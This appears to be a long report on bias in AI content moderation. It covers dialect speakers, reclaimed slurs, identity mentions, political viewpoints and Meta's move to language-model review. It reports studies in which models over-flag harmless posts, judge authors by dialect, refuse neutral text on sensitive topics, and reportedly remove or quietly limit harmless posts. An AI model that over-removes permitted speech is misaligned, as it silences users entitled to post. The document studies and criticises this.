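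Most communities don't ban anger, but a model that labels friendly teasing as anger could easily label it as a personal attack too. Dorn and colleagues found that profanity was part of the cause of this mislabelling. Profane features of the dialect, such as "his ass", influenced the models and the outside annotators more than the dialect's own speakers. The evidence is limited because only three annotators spoke the dialect, one person alone labelled about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

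The problem affects models from more than one company. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, on more than 17,000 real tweets and their standard English translations. The models had to label each version positive, negative or neutral, and the two versions received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. A language model wrote the translations, so changes in meaning may explain some of these differences. A different label also isn't necessarily a harsher one.

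Nobody seems to have directly tested current language models on real posts by dialect speakers, using a community's actual rules and correct answers from people who speak the dialect. Without that test, nobody can say whether the fivefold gap that Sap and colleagues measured in 2019 has closed, shrunk or changed form in the models that now moderate communities.

### Fifty dialects, made by rule

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, covers disinformation. It used a set of rules to rewrite true and false claims from standard American English into 50 dialects, then tested 16 detection systems on them. A false positive here is a true claim that a system labels fake, so the results are more relevant to moderation rules against misinformation than to those about civility.

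Which error rose depended on how the researchers had trained the system and on who had written the text:

| System and text | Error that rose in dialect | Average rise (percentage points) | Dialects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on standard English; human-written text | Missed disinformation | 1.4 | 33 of 50 |
| Trained on standard English; AI-written text | False positives | 0.6 | 50 of 50 |
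| Trained on dialect text only | False positives | 4.7 | 43 of 50 |
| Trained on dialect and standard English | False positives | 11.3 | 50 of 50 |
| Language models without task training | False positives | 8.3 | 48 of 48 |

The 11.3 figure is largely due to a single older neural network, whose false positive rate rose by 43.5 points. The last row is the most relevant to language model moderators but the least trustworthy. The six models were small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and some declined to answer for as many as 98% of the dialect texts. The figures for one of them, Mistral-7B, are also inconsistent. Lucas and colleagues report that it missed 99.3% of the disinformation in dialect but had an F1 score of 78.3%. These can't describe the same test, because a system that missed that much could score no higher than about 51% on the version of F1 they used.

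Lucas and colleagues trained systems on one dialect and tested them on the others. The systems did worst on Maltese English, Australian vernacular English and the English of southeast England, which are not the dialects that most research on bias has studied. They did best on Scottish and Welsh English, but the difference was modest, with average scores of about 85% on the easiest dialects and 80% on the hardest.

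Lucas and colleagues examined about 31,000 errors that appeared only after they changed the dialect. False positives outnumbered misses by 6.5 to 1. In 81% of the false positives, the system's confidence was above 95%, so raising the threshold a little would stop few of those posts from being flagged.

The dialect text is a serious limitation because the rules change grammar but add none of the slang, humor or spelling that people use when they write in a dialect. Some of the output is also odd, such as "Our democracys are" for "Our democracy is". Lucas and colleagues argue that systems would do even worse on natural dialect, which differs from standard English in more ways. Other researchers have found that artificial African American English understates the effects of the real dialect. But a system may do worse on "democracys" just because it looks like a mistake, and speakers of a real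 dialect wouldn't necessarily write it.

The table also shows why a low false positive rate alone is poor evidence of fair treatment: a system can achieve one by failing to recognize any harm in a dialect. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a vendor of safety software, found the same problem with whole languages. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated if they counted only false positives. Simply making a system less sensitive to a dialect would also leave the dialect's speakers with less protection from abuse.

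### Judging the post and judging its author

A model can also interpret a post correctly and still rate its writer less favorably. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied this bias in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Without mentioning race, they showed 12 models texts such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and standard English versions of them, and asked what the speaker was like.

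The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant that had no bearing on the crime, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of those who spoke standard English. The same models described African Americans much more favorably when the researchers asked about them openly. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing can't explain it.

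Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more of the hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback improved only what the models said openly about Black people. The newest model in the study was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current models.

More recent evidence is consistent with this but weaker. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open-weight models to complete descriptions of would-be tenants, neighbors and roommates. Negative adjectives became slightly more likely when the person spoke African American English or Nigerian Pidgin, but the effects were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Some opposites also became more likely together, such as "loud" and "quiet" for Nigerian Pidgin. This looks more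 like unreliable predictions in an unfamiliar dialect than a stereotype.

None of this measures moderation, where a model normally has to judge whether a post broke a rule. Prejudice against the author shouldn't affect whether a post contains a banned link. It is more likely to matter when a rule depends on motive, as rules against trolling or bad faith do, because the model then has to guess what sort of person is writing. The two biases could also need different remedies. Teaching a model what "his ass" means would help with misread posts, but the results from Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it might not reduce prejudice against the speaker.

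Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that dialect can make a chatbot less cautious about answering, so dialect does not always make models stricter.

### Second-language writers and rules against AI text

Language models also handle second-language English less well than standard American English. *Trans-EnV* (2025) rewrote six general benchmarks into 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English. Models had particular trouble with the second-language versions, although reasoning models did better. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather than moderation, so the results show only that models are more likely to misunderstand second-language writers.

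Rules against AI-written posts create a more specific risk that moderators will mistake second-language writing for a chatbot's. For example, someone in the cycling community who learned English at school might write a careful, plainly worded post about chain wear, and a moderator might wrongly suspect that a chatbot wrote it and remove it.

Early AI detectors often misclassified second-language writers' work as AI-generated. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

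Many of those detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their text has low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a small English vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

Perplexity should affect dialect speakers in the opposite way. In Abdullah and Orji's texts, average perplexity was 243 for African American English, 71 for standard American English and 46 for formal Nigerian English. A detector that looks for low perplexity would tend to pass the African American English and flag the Nigerian English. But a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may be why their perplexity was so low.

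The bias isn't inevitable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors using essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. But they trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of essay. Reddit comments are much shorter and can be about anything, so the result doesn't show that a detector would be as fair on them.

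Reddit moderators often judge for themselves whether a post is AI-generated. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators and found that, without a dependable detector, they relied on rules of thumb about what such text looks like. If moderators treat stiff phrasing or flawless textbook grammar as a warning sign, they will suspect careful second-language writers, as well as people who wrote a post in their own language and used AI only to translate it. Whether a translated post breaks the rule depends on what the community meant by "AI-written".

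## Can models tell reclaimed slurs and identity talk from abuse?

Whether "dyke" is friendly depends on who says it and to whom. The friends invited to the "dyke ride" know who wrote the post and who usually comes along, but a language model moderator often has only the text, or at most the thread above it.

The meaning of such words also changes over time. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) traces how "queer" went from meaning "odd" or "strange" to being a derogatory word for homosexual by 1914, and how activists had reclaimed it by the late 20th century. People still use it in both the derogatory and the reclaimed sense.

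Systems that react mainly to particular words can mistake harmless speech for abuse. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which a toxicity algorithm rated tweets by drag queens from a television contest as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), one older classifier labelled 8% of a collection of harmless queer slang as toxic, and another labelled 31%. The examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores.

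### Community members disagree too

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Six people judged 100 posts containing the n-word, six judged 100 containing the f-word (the anti-gay slur), and nine judged 100 containing the b-word.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. When annotators judged whether a word was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. One annotator took a tweet about women who "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

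The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective API's score for identity attacks. For the n-word, the two differed by 42 percentage points on average when the author was supposed to be Black, but by only 14 when the author wasn't. Perspective gave every n-word post a score of at least 0.40, in effect scoring them all as if outsiders had written them. For the b-word, its scores were slightly closer to the annotators' answers when the author was supposed to belong to the group.

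### Nine systems and 300 posts

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to see whether language models did better than Perspective. They took the majority's answer for each post as correct, so about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. They tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. All eight newer systems first came out in 2024 or earlier.

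The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If a model agrees with the annotators on 60% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.20. A model that agrees less often than chance gets a negative kappa.

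For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Among the individual slurs, it was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation ever beat that, both with extra definitions in the prompt.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3's policy covers speech that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for who they are, which a reclaimed slur doesn't do. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always as hate. The moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than the general models. ShieldGemma did better than the general model it was built on, while WildGuard came last. Whether someone loses a post that reclaims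 a slur may therefore depend on which vendor the platform chose.

Chance and Chang suggest that the systems recognize reclaimed language better when dominant groups use it too, as they do with the b-word. That may be true, but the kappa scores are weak evidence for it. Annotators agreed on the n-word no more often than would be expected by chance, so the majority's answer was close to arbitrary and no model could have matched it reliably. The three slurs also rank in the same order by annotator agreement as by model score. Perspective's n-word scores are better evidence that Black users are at a disadvantage, because they were compared with the share of annotators who would report a post, which didn't require a single correct answer.

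The test also used some systems for a task they weren't built to do. WildGuard checks requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" label as "derogatory". In the human labels, "derogatory" included every post that most annotators didn't consider reclaimed, even some f-word posts about cigarettes and at least one b-word post about a dog. A model that correctly classified these posts as not hateful could still lose points.

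Just over half of the posts came from existing hate speech and toxicity datasets, and the researchers used a classifier to pick texts it rated either highly toxic or not toxic. The error rates therefore don't transfer to everyday conversation, and they are imprecise because there were only 100 posts per slur.

### Does it help to define reclamation in the prompt?

An operator who uses policy-as-prompt could tell the model what a reclaimed slur is. Chance and Chang tried this, which they call steering. They first asked models whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, which of eight contexts it appeared in, such as quotation or sarcasm, and for brief reasons, without defining any of the labels. Their second prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" and derogatory use as disparaging. It also defined each context. For ShieldGemma, which scores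 a post against a written policy, they instead added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't be steered this way.

The changes helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. WildChat's accuracy at identifying which of the eight contexts a slur appeared in also fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it kept choosing the same three contexts.

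ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the extra sentence mostly made the model more lenient. It lowered violation scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. That gap is weak evidence of better judgment because it didn't hold for every slur. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, the derogatory posts' scores fell further. Because most of the posts were reclaimed uses, leniency alone raises F1, and a system that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.74.

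The general models also gave different reasons when the prompt included the definitions. They mostly repeated the prompt's own vocabulary, whichever label they chose, where before they had mentioned things like emoji, hashtags and affectionate tone. "Reclamatory", a word from the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the contextual judgment the task needs. Their test doesn't isolate the effect of definitions, though, because the second prompt also told the general models to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made that assumption from the start, but the first prompt didn't mention it, so some of the improvement may have come from adding the assumption rather than the definitions.

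### Telling a model who wrote the post

An earlier experiment separated the two kinds of help. To build a test set called QueerReclaimLex, Dorn and colleagues collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and looked for uses of slurs that seemed harmless but that a toxicity classifier had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each with a blank to make 109 templates, such as one wishing for "another [slur] coworker". Then they filled the blanks with eight words, from "queer" to much harsher ones.

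Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the resulting sentences, two to each sentence. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% harmful if the author didn't. Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm they were given. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively, applied only to authors outside the group.

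Dorn and colleagues then tested three language models first released in 2023 or earlier. One prompt gave only the definition of harm and the post. Another added that a member of the group had written the post, and a third also included four worked examples with explanations. The false positive rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, the share of harmful sentences caught and the 15.5% base rate.

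| Model | Harmless insider posts flagged, text only | Same, with authorship and examples | Harmful insider posts caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 97%, then 90% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70% | 21% | 90%, then 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 11% | 65%, then 28% |

Giving the models examples cut false positives by more than half in all three, although Mistral also began to miss most of the harmful posts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 lost far less of their ability to detect harmful posts, so for them the change was more than general leniency. Stating the author's identity without examples had much less effect. Llama 2 still flagged about three-quarters of the harmless posts, slightly more than it did without that information.

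Some sentences made the author's identity fairly clear, such as by saying "some of us" about the group. Dorn and colleagues report that the models did even worse on these, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. But F1 here measures success at finding harmful posts, and the published figures imply that only about 15 of these 464 sentences were harmful, so even a modest false positive rate produces a low score. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences in this group, compared with 81% overall. The models may therefore have made some use of the clue, but not nearly enough.

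These rates are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary posts, since the templates came from tweets that a classifier had already mislabeled. Swapping in other slurs also made some sentences less natural. Current models may well follow such clues better, but neither this test nor Chance and Chang's included any.

### Posts that only mention an identity

A moderation system can flag a post for mentioning that someone is gay, Muslim or disabled, even if the post contains no slur. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) measured this by dividing the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts. A ratio of 2 means that a system wrongly flags texts about that group at twice the overall rate.

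The researchers ran about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 24,000 longer ones, mostly film and television summaries, through five systems: Perspective, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic. They used human labels to decide which short texts were acceptable. For the summaries, they used age ratings and counted anything rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds as acceptable.

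On the short texts, OpenAI's endpoint had its highest false positive rate for non-Christian religions. That rate was 2.19 times its overall rate of about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of acceptable texts on that subject. Llama Guard's highest ratio was 2.33, for texts about white people. Perspective did best, and its worst result was for LGBT topics, where typical scores were 1.58 times the overall level. The figures for Claude are inconsistent, because an overall rate of 60% and a ratio of 1.97 for texts about white people would mean it flagged more than 100% of them.

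Texts about disability were more likely to be flagged for self-harm, texts about sexual orientation (straight as well as LGBT) for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

Artificial phrases that differ only in an identity word, such as "hug gay" and "hug male", provide the clearest evidence that the word alone can trigger a flag. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT words at 3.59 times its overall rate. It flagged none of the acceptable phrases about men, women, white people or Christians. OpenAI had trained the endpoint on phrases like these, which apparently solved the problem for most groups but not for LGBT people.

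For ordinary comments, the ratios are harder to interpret because they depend on what a text is about, not who wrote it. For example, a hostile remark about Muslims counts as a text about a non-Christian religion. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of the short texts that OpenAI's endpoint had supposedly flagged by mistake. Politics came up in 42 of them, and 23 expressed bias against a named group, so some of those 23 flags may have been reasonable despite the original labels.

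### Should the author's identity count?

If the same sentence is harmless from one person and abusive from another, a moderator that ignores who wrote it will get some cases wrong. Ignoring identity also isn't neutral if the system treats everyone as an outsider by default. But a platform that wants to consider identity has to ask people about it or guess.

Researchers are already building systems that use people's profiles. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Italian and Spanish tweets. One track included the biographies of the users who wrote the tweets. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) based their entry on the assumption that LGBTQ+ people are more likely, on average, to use these slurs in a reclaimed way.

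An author's biography can show whether a slur is reclaimed. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) quotes a Spanish tweet that greets "maricones" and "bolleras", two words often used as insults for gay men and lesbians. In her profile, the tweet's author writes that people call her a feminist, a red and a "bollera". But biographies aren't always necessary. A small classifier that Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues trained on the tweets' text alone reached an F1 of 0.81 on reclaimed uses in Italian. It reached only 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English, so how much the text reveals seems to vary a lot between datasets.

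Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even to make moderation more accurate, because it supports surveillance. The objection is serious because a list of users whom a platform believes to be gay or transgender could do great harm if it leaked or a hostile government demanded it. Wrong guesses would also introduce new errors. Users take risks when they volunteer the information, too. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans".

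Profiles are also easy to fake. If a moderation system were more lenient with lesbians, a harasser could claim to be one in seconds. A partial answer is to let identity affect how the system reads ambiguous words, but not excuse clear abuse. Impostors would then gain only in ambiguous cases, and the rule would also not excuse real members of a group who use its slurs to attack each other. The annotators in *IYKYK* seem to have worked roughly this way. When they considered a post derogatory, they tended to make the same decision about reporting it whoever the author was.

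A system could avoid profiles and use only what people reveal in the post or thread. That would protect the writer who says "some of us", but not someone who doesn't want to come out to strangers just to keep a joke online.

The permission could also be given to the community instead of the person. A lesbian cycling group could write in its rules that members call themselves dykes and that using the word to insult someone is still forbidden. Nobody would have to prove their identity, and moderators who know the regulars could deal with impostors. This seems the best option for a small group with a shared identity, but it offers little to a Black user on a large general forum. The group would also need to test the new wording on real insults, since ShieldGemma became more lenient toward those as well.

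Chance and Chang propose sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers and involving the affected communities in setting policy. Reviewers from those communities would know things that the model doesn't, but they wouldn't always agree on who may use a slur. One trans person interviewed for *IYKYK*, for example, didn't use the f-slur because they felt it belonged to gay men.

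## Are dissenting opinions removed more often?

A moderator may remove a post against compulsory helmets because of its viewpoint, in which case an equally polite post in favor would have stayed up. Or it may remove posts about helmets regardless of which side they take. Tone is another possible reason, since people who argue against a majority often sound angry or sarcastic. Helmet opponents may also break a rule more often, for example by quoting injury statistics without the source that the community requires.

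A moderation model shows viewpoint bias only if it removes posts because of the opinions they express. A model that removes too many posts because of their topic or tone can still silence dissenters if they raise that topic or use that tone more often than other users.

### Why removal rates don't settle it

Suppose the cycling community requires a source for every statistic. In one month (the numbers are invented), members write 9,000 posts in favor of compulsory helmets and 1,000 against. The model removes 338 of the posts in favor, or 3.8%, and 108 of the posts against, or 10.8%. Because the model removed nearly three times as large a share of their posts, opponents accuse the moderators of censorship.

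Two very different situations could produce these totals. In both, supporters break the rule in 2% of their posts, and the model catches 90% of all violations and wrongly flags 2% of supporters' innocent posts. The difference lies in what happens to the other side:

| The 1,000 posts against helmets | If opponents break the rule more | If the model is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 100 | 20 |
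| Violations removed | 90 | 18 |
| Innocent posts removed | 18 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 9.2% |
| Total removed | 108 | 108 |

The removal rates are identical, but the biased model wrongly removes five times as many of the opponents' posts. Someone has to check the removed posts, and a sample of those left up, against the rule to tell the situations apart. Equal removal rates for the two sides wouldn't prove that a model is unbiased either, because it could be wrongly removing more posts from the side that breaks the rule less often.

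A difference in conduct seems to explain at least part of the well-known gap in suspension rates between pro-Trump and pro-Biden Twitter users. In the *Nature* paper *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had shared far more links to low-quality news sites and were more likely to be bots.

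The label "low-quality" could reflect the politics of whoever rates the sites, so Mosleh and colleagues repeated the comparison with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone. The gap in sharing remained. They conclude that a politically neutral policy against misinformation would still have penalized the two sides unequally. The researchers couldn't see why Twitter suspended each account, so the study doesn't prove that Twitter's policy was neutral.

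In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) reached a similar result for YouTube comments. Among 84,068 comments on 258 videos, those under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear. But the researchers found no evidence of political bias after accounting for hate speech and other differences between the comments. Both studies are a reason to read removal statistics carefully, but they predate language model moderators and so aren't evidence of how today's models behave.

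### The same words with different politics

An experiment can avoid the problem by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the political group it describes. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave OpenAI's moderation endpoint the same negative sentences about different groups. The system flagged insults to liberals as hateful more often than identical insults to conservatives, so a forum that relied on it to remove posts would have removed more of those insulting liberals. OpenAI has since released a newer moderation model, which may behave differently.

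In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. They changed the supposed author but not the text. With no author named, the models gave very similar answers. When the prompt attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, agreement fell in all four models, including DeepSeek's. This shows that a detail about the author can change how a model judges an unchanged opinion, which matters if an operator includes profiles in the prompt. The study didn't measure moderation, however, and a model that disagrees with a statement won't necessarily remove it.

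For misinformation, the closest test is of how models rate news sources. Many communities ban links to unreliable sites, and a model may have to decide which sites those are. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2025) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news outlets. The models agreed with each other much more (an average correlation of 0.79) than with human experts (0.50). All nine showed a liberal bias in how they rated American outlets. A conservative who linked to a sound article might therefore be more likely to have the post removed, but the study did not test post removal.

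These results lean the same way politically, but they don't show how many more legitimate conservative posts a current model would remove. To estimate that, researchers would have to write matched posts that argue opposite sides in otherwise identical wording, give a model a real community's rules, and count the legitimate posts it wrongly removes on each side. Such tests seem scarce, and each study above replaces part of that design with something easier to measure.

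### Giving the model a side

Yang and Menczer found that the models' ratings leaned liberal by default. When they told the models to take a partisan role, the ratings shifted strongly toward outlets on that side, so a sentence in the prompt can make the lean conservative.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models classify harmful content while playing characters with different political views. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the characters differed in how readily they called something harmful. In larger models especially, characters agreed more with others on their own political side and less with those on the opposing side. On a task about political targets, the characters tended to defend their own side and play down harm in attacks on the other.

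A moderation model is more likely to pick up a partisan slant from the community description that often accompanies the rules than from an explicit instruction, which few operators would give. "You moderate a forum for progressive cyclists" may only tell the model what members discuss, or it may act as a weak persona and make conservative members' posts look more hostile. Neither study tested this, but an operator could check by running the same posts with and without the description.

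Training data can also bias a model toward the political left or right. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave older language models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then taught them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against minorities, and the right-leaning ones at detecting hate against groups such as white people and men. When detecting misinformation, each was stricter toward sources with the opposite leaning.

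### When the topic or the tone is the trigger

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested moderation on text containing almost no opinion. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 issues, from gun policy to subjects censored on the Chinese web. They asked GPT-4.1 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and DeepSeek to repeat the passages, and ran the same text through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Wikipedia articles are meant to be neutral and dry, so a refusal is most likely a reaction to the subject.

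Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the system. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on nearly every topic. DeepSeek refused topics that are sensitive in China at high rates, while OpenAI's systems did not.

The refusals also changed without announcement. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills around the same time. Dai and colleagues consider the possible link worth investigating but don't claim that the bill caused the change.

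A model that refuses to repeat a passage might well leave up a post containing it. If a moderation model did remove posts for discussing these topics, though, it would usually affect some users more than others. In a forum where most people avoid discussing abortion pills, nearly all the removed posts would come from the few who want to discuss them.

Models can also apply a rule about tone too strictly, as an early study of Wikipedia shows. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave language models the site's neutral point of view policy and asked them to identify edits that broke it. On a set where half the edits were biased, the models were right 64% of the time. Some found bias too often and others too rarely, even though they had the same policy.

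The researchers also asked the models for neutral rewrites. The models removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but also changed much that the editors had left alone. Paid online workers judged the AI versions more neutral than the editors' in 70% of cases, so these outsiders preferred a stricter reading of the rule than the community applied. On a discussion forum, a model could also apply a rule like "stay civil and balanced" more strictly than the community does. If it treated firm disagreement as a lack of balance, it would mostly hurt people arguing for unpopular views. The models in this study were current in 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may edit less heavily.

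### Human moderators take sides too

Human moderators, the alternative to language models, have political views that may affect what they remove. In *Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation*, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) found that Reddit's volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. The study observed real removals and didn't randomize opinions, so unmeasured differences between the comments could explain part of the result. Even so, it is closer to direct evidence of viewpoint bias on a live platform than anything yet available for language models.

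Kim and colleagues found that moderators of r/Games often removed criticism of game companies, which suggests that bias against dissenting opinions extends beyond politics. Moderators can be biased in this way without being dishonest, because sarcasm that feels like a joke from an ally feels like trolling from an opponent.

People also disagree about what a fair rule would be, and choosing a human or automated moderator doesn't resolve that. In *Partisan Conflict over Content Moderation Is More Than Disagreement about Facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) found that even when Republicans agreed that a news headline was false, they were about half as likely as Democrats to want a platform to remove it.

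A model could plausibly improve on a partisan volunteer, since it has no feud with any member and an operator can test it on matched posts before using it. But a model trained on biased moderators' past removals would lose that advantage and extend their bias to posts they never had time to read. Members who dislike a subreddit's moderators can often find another subreddit, but moving would help less if the same model moderated both.

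### Minority views in science and medicine

In February 2021 Facebook said it would remove claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the ban that May, as the origin of the virus became openly debated. Better models don't prevent suppression that comes from the rule itself. A moderator that applied this rule perfectly would have removed every such post in the meantime, and by the usual measures none of those removals would have been false positives.

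When a rule bans "medical misinformation" without saying which claims are false, the model has to decide. It has learned mostly from text written before a cutoff date, in which the majority view appears far more often than the minority one, so a post that accurately describes a new result could look like a fringe claim. This worry is plausible but so far untested. There seem to be no published experiments in which language model moderators judge matched posts for and against a scientific consensus, with experts deciding which posts are legitimate. The closest evidence is the refusals of text about medication abortion, but those concern a medical topic rather than a dissenting medical opinion.

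Such an experiment would be hard to run because experts would disagree about some of the answers. It would be easier to start with posts that ask a question or report a personal experience, such as a patient describing a side effect that doctors consider unlikely. A moderator enforcing a rule against false claims shouldn't remove such posts, whichever theory turns out to be right.

### Meta moves review to language models

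Meta is the largest current case. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people involved in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

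Meta reported that in early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced mistakes in that category by more than 60%. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The other results concerned impersonation, stolen accounts and fraudulent ads. None of the results covered political opinion, where the correct decision is much harder to determine.

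The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's latest moderation plan could protect legitimate speech from false positives if it met its goals. The board had raised the problem of false positives for years.

Meta quickly shifted much of its review work from people to language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aims for 90% or more in some categories by the end of 2026. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of the same newspaper's reporting, dates the 50% figure to 2025.

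Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Those figures could both be true even if the models wrongly remove as many posts as humans do. Suppose human reviewers catch 70 of 100 violations and wrongly remove 20 legitimate posts, making 50 errors in all. Models that catch 10% more violations would catch 77 and miss 23. If they make 13% fewer errors, or about 43, then about 20 of those are still wrongful removals.

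Some Meta employees are worried about the models, according to The Decoder. One insider said that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit their reach, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The Decoder also reports that Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, so they could have picked up any political bias in those decisions.

### Three political accounts in autumn 2026

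On October 17, 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition, which organizes protests against President Trump, during a national day of action on early voting. The account reappeared after about 90 minutes. Its administrators couldn't use it for more than four hours after the suspension, according to a letter from the No Kings Coalition (2026) to Meta's chief executive.

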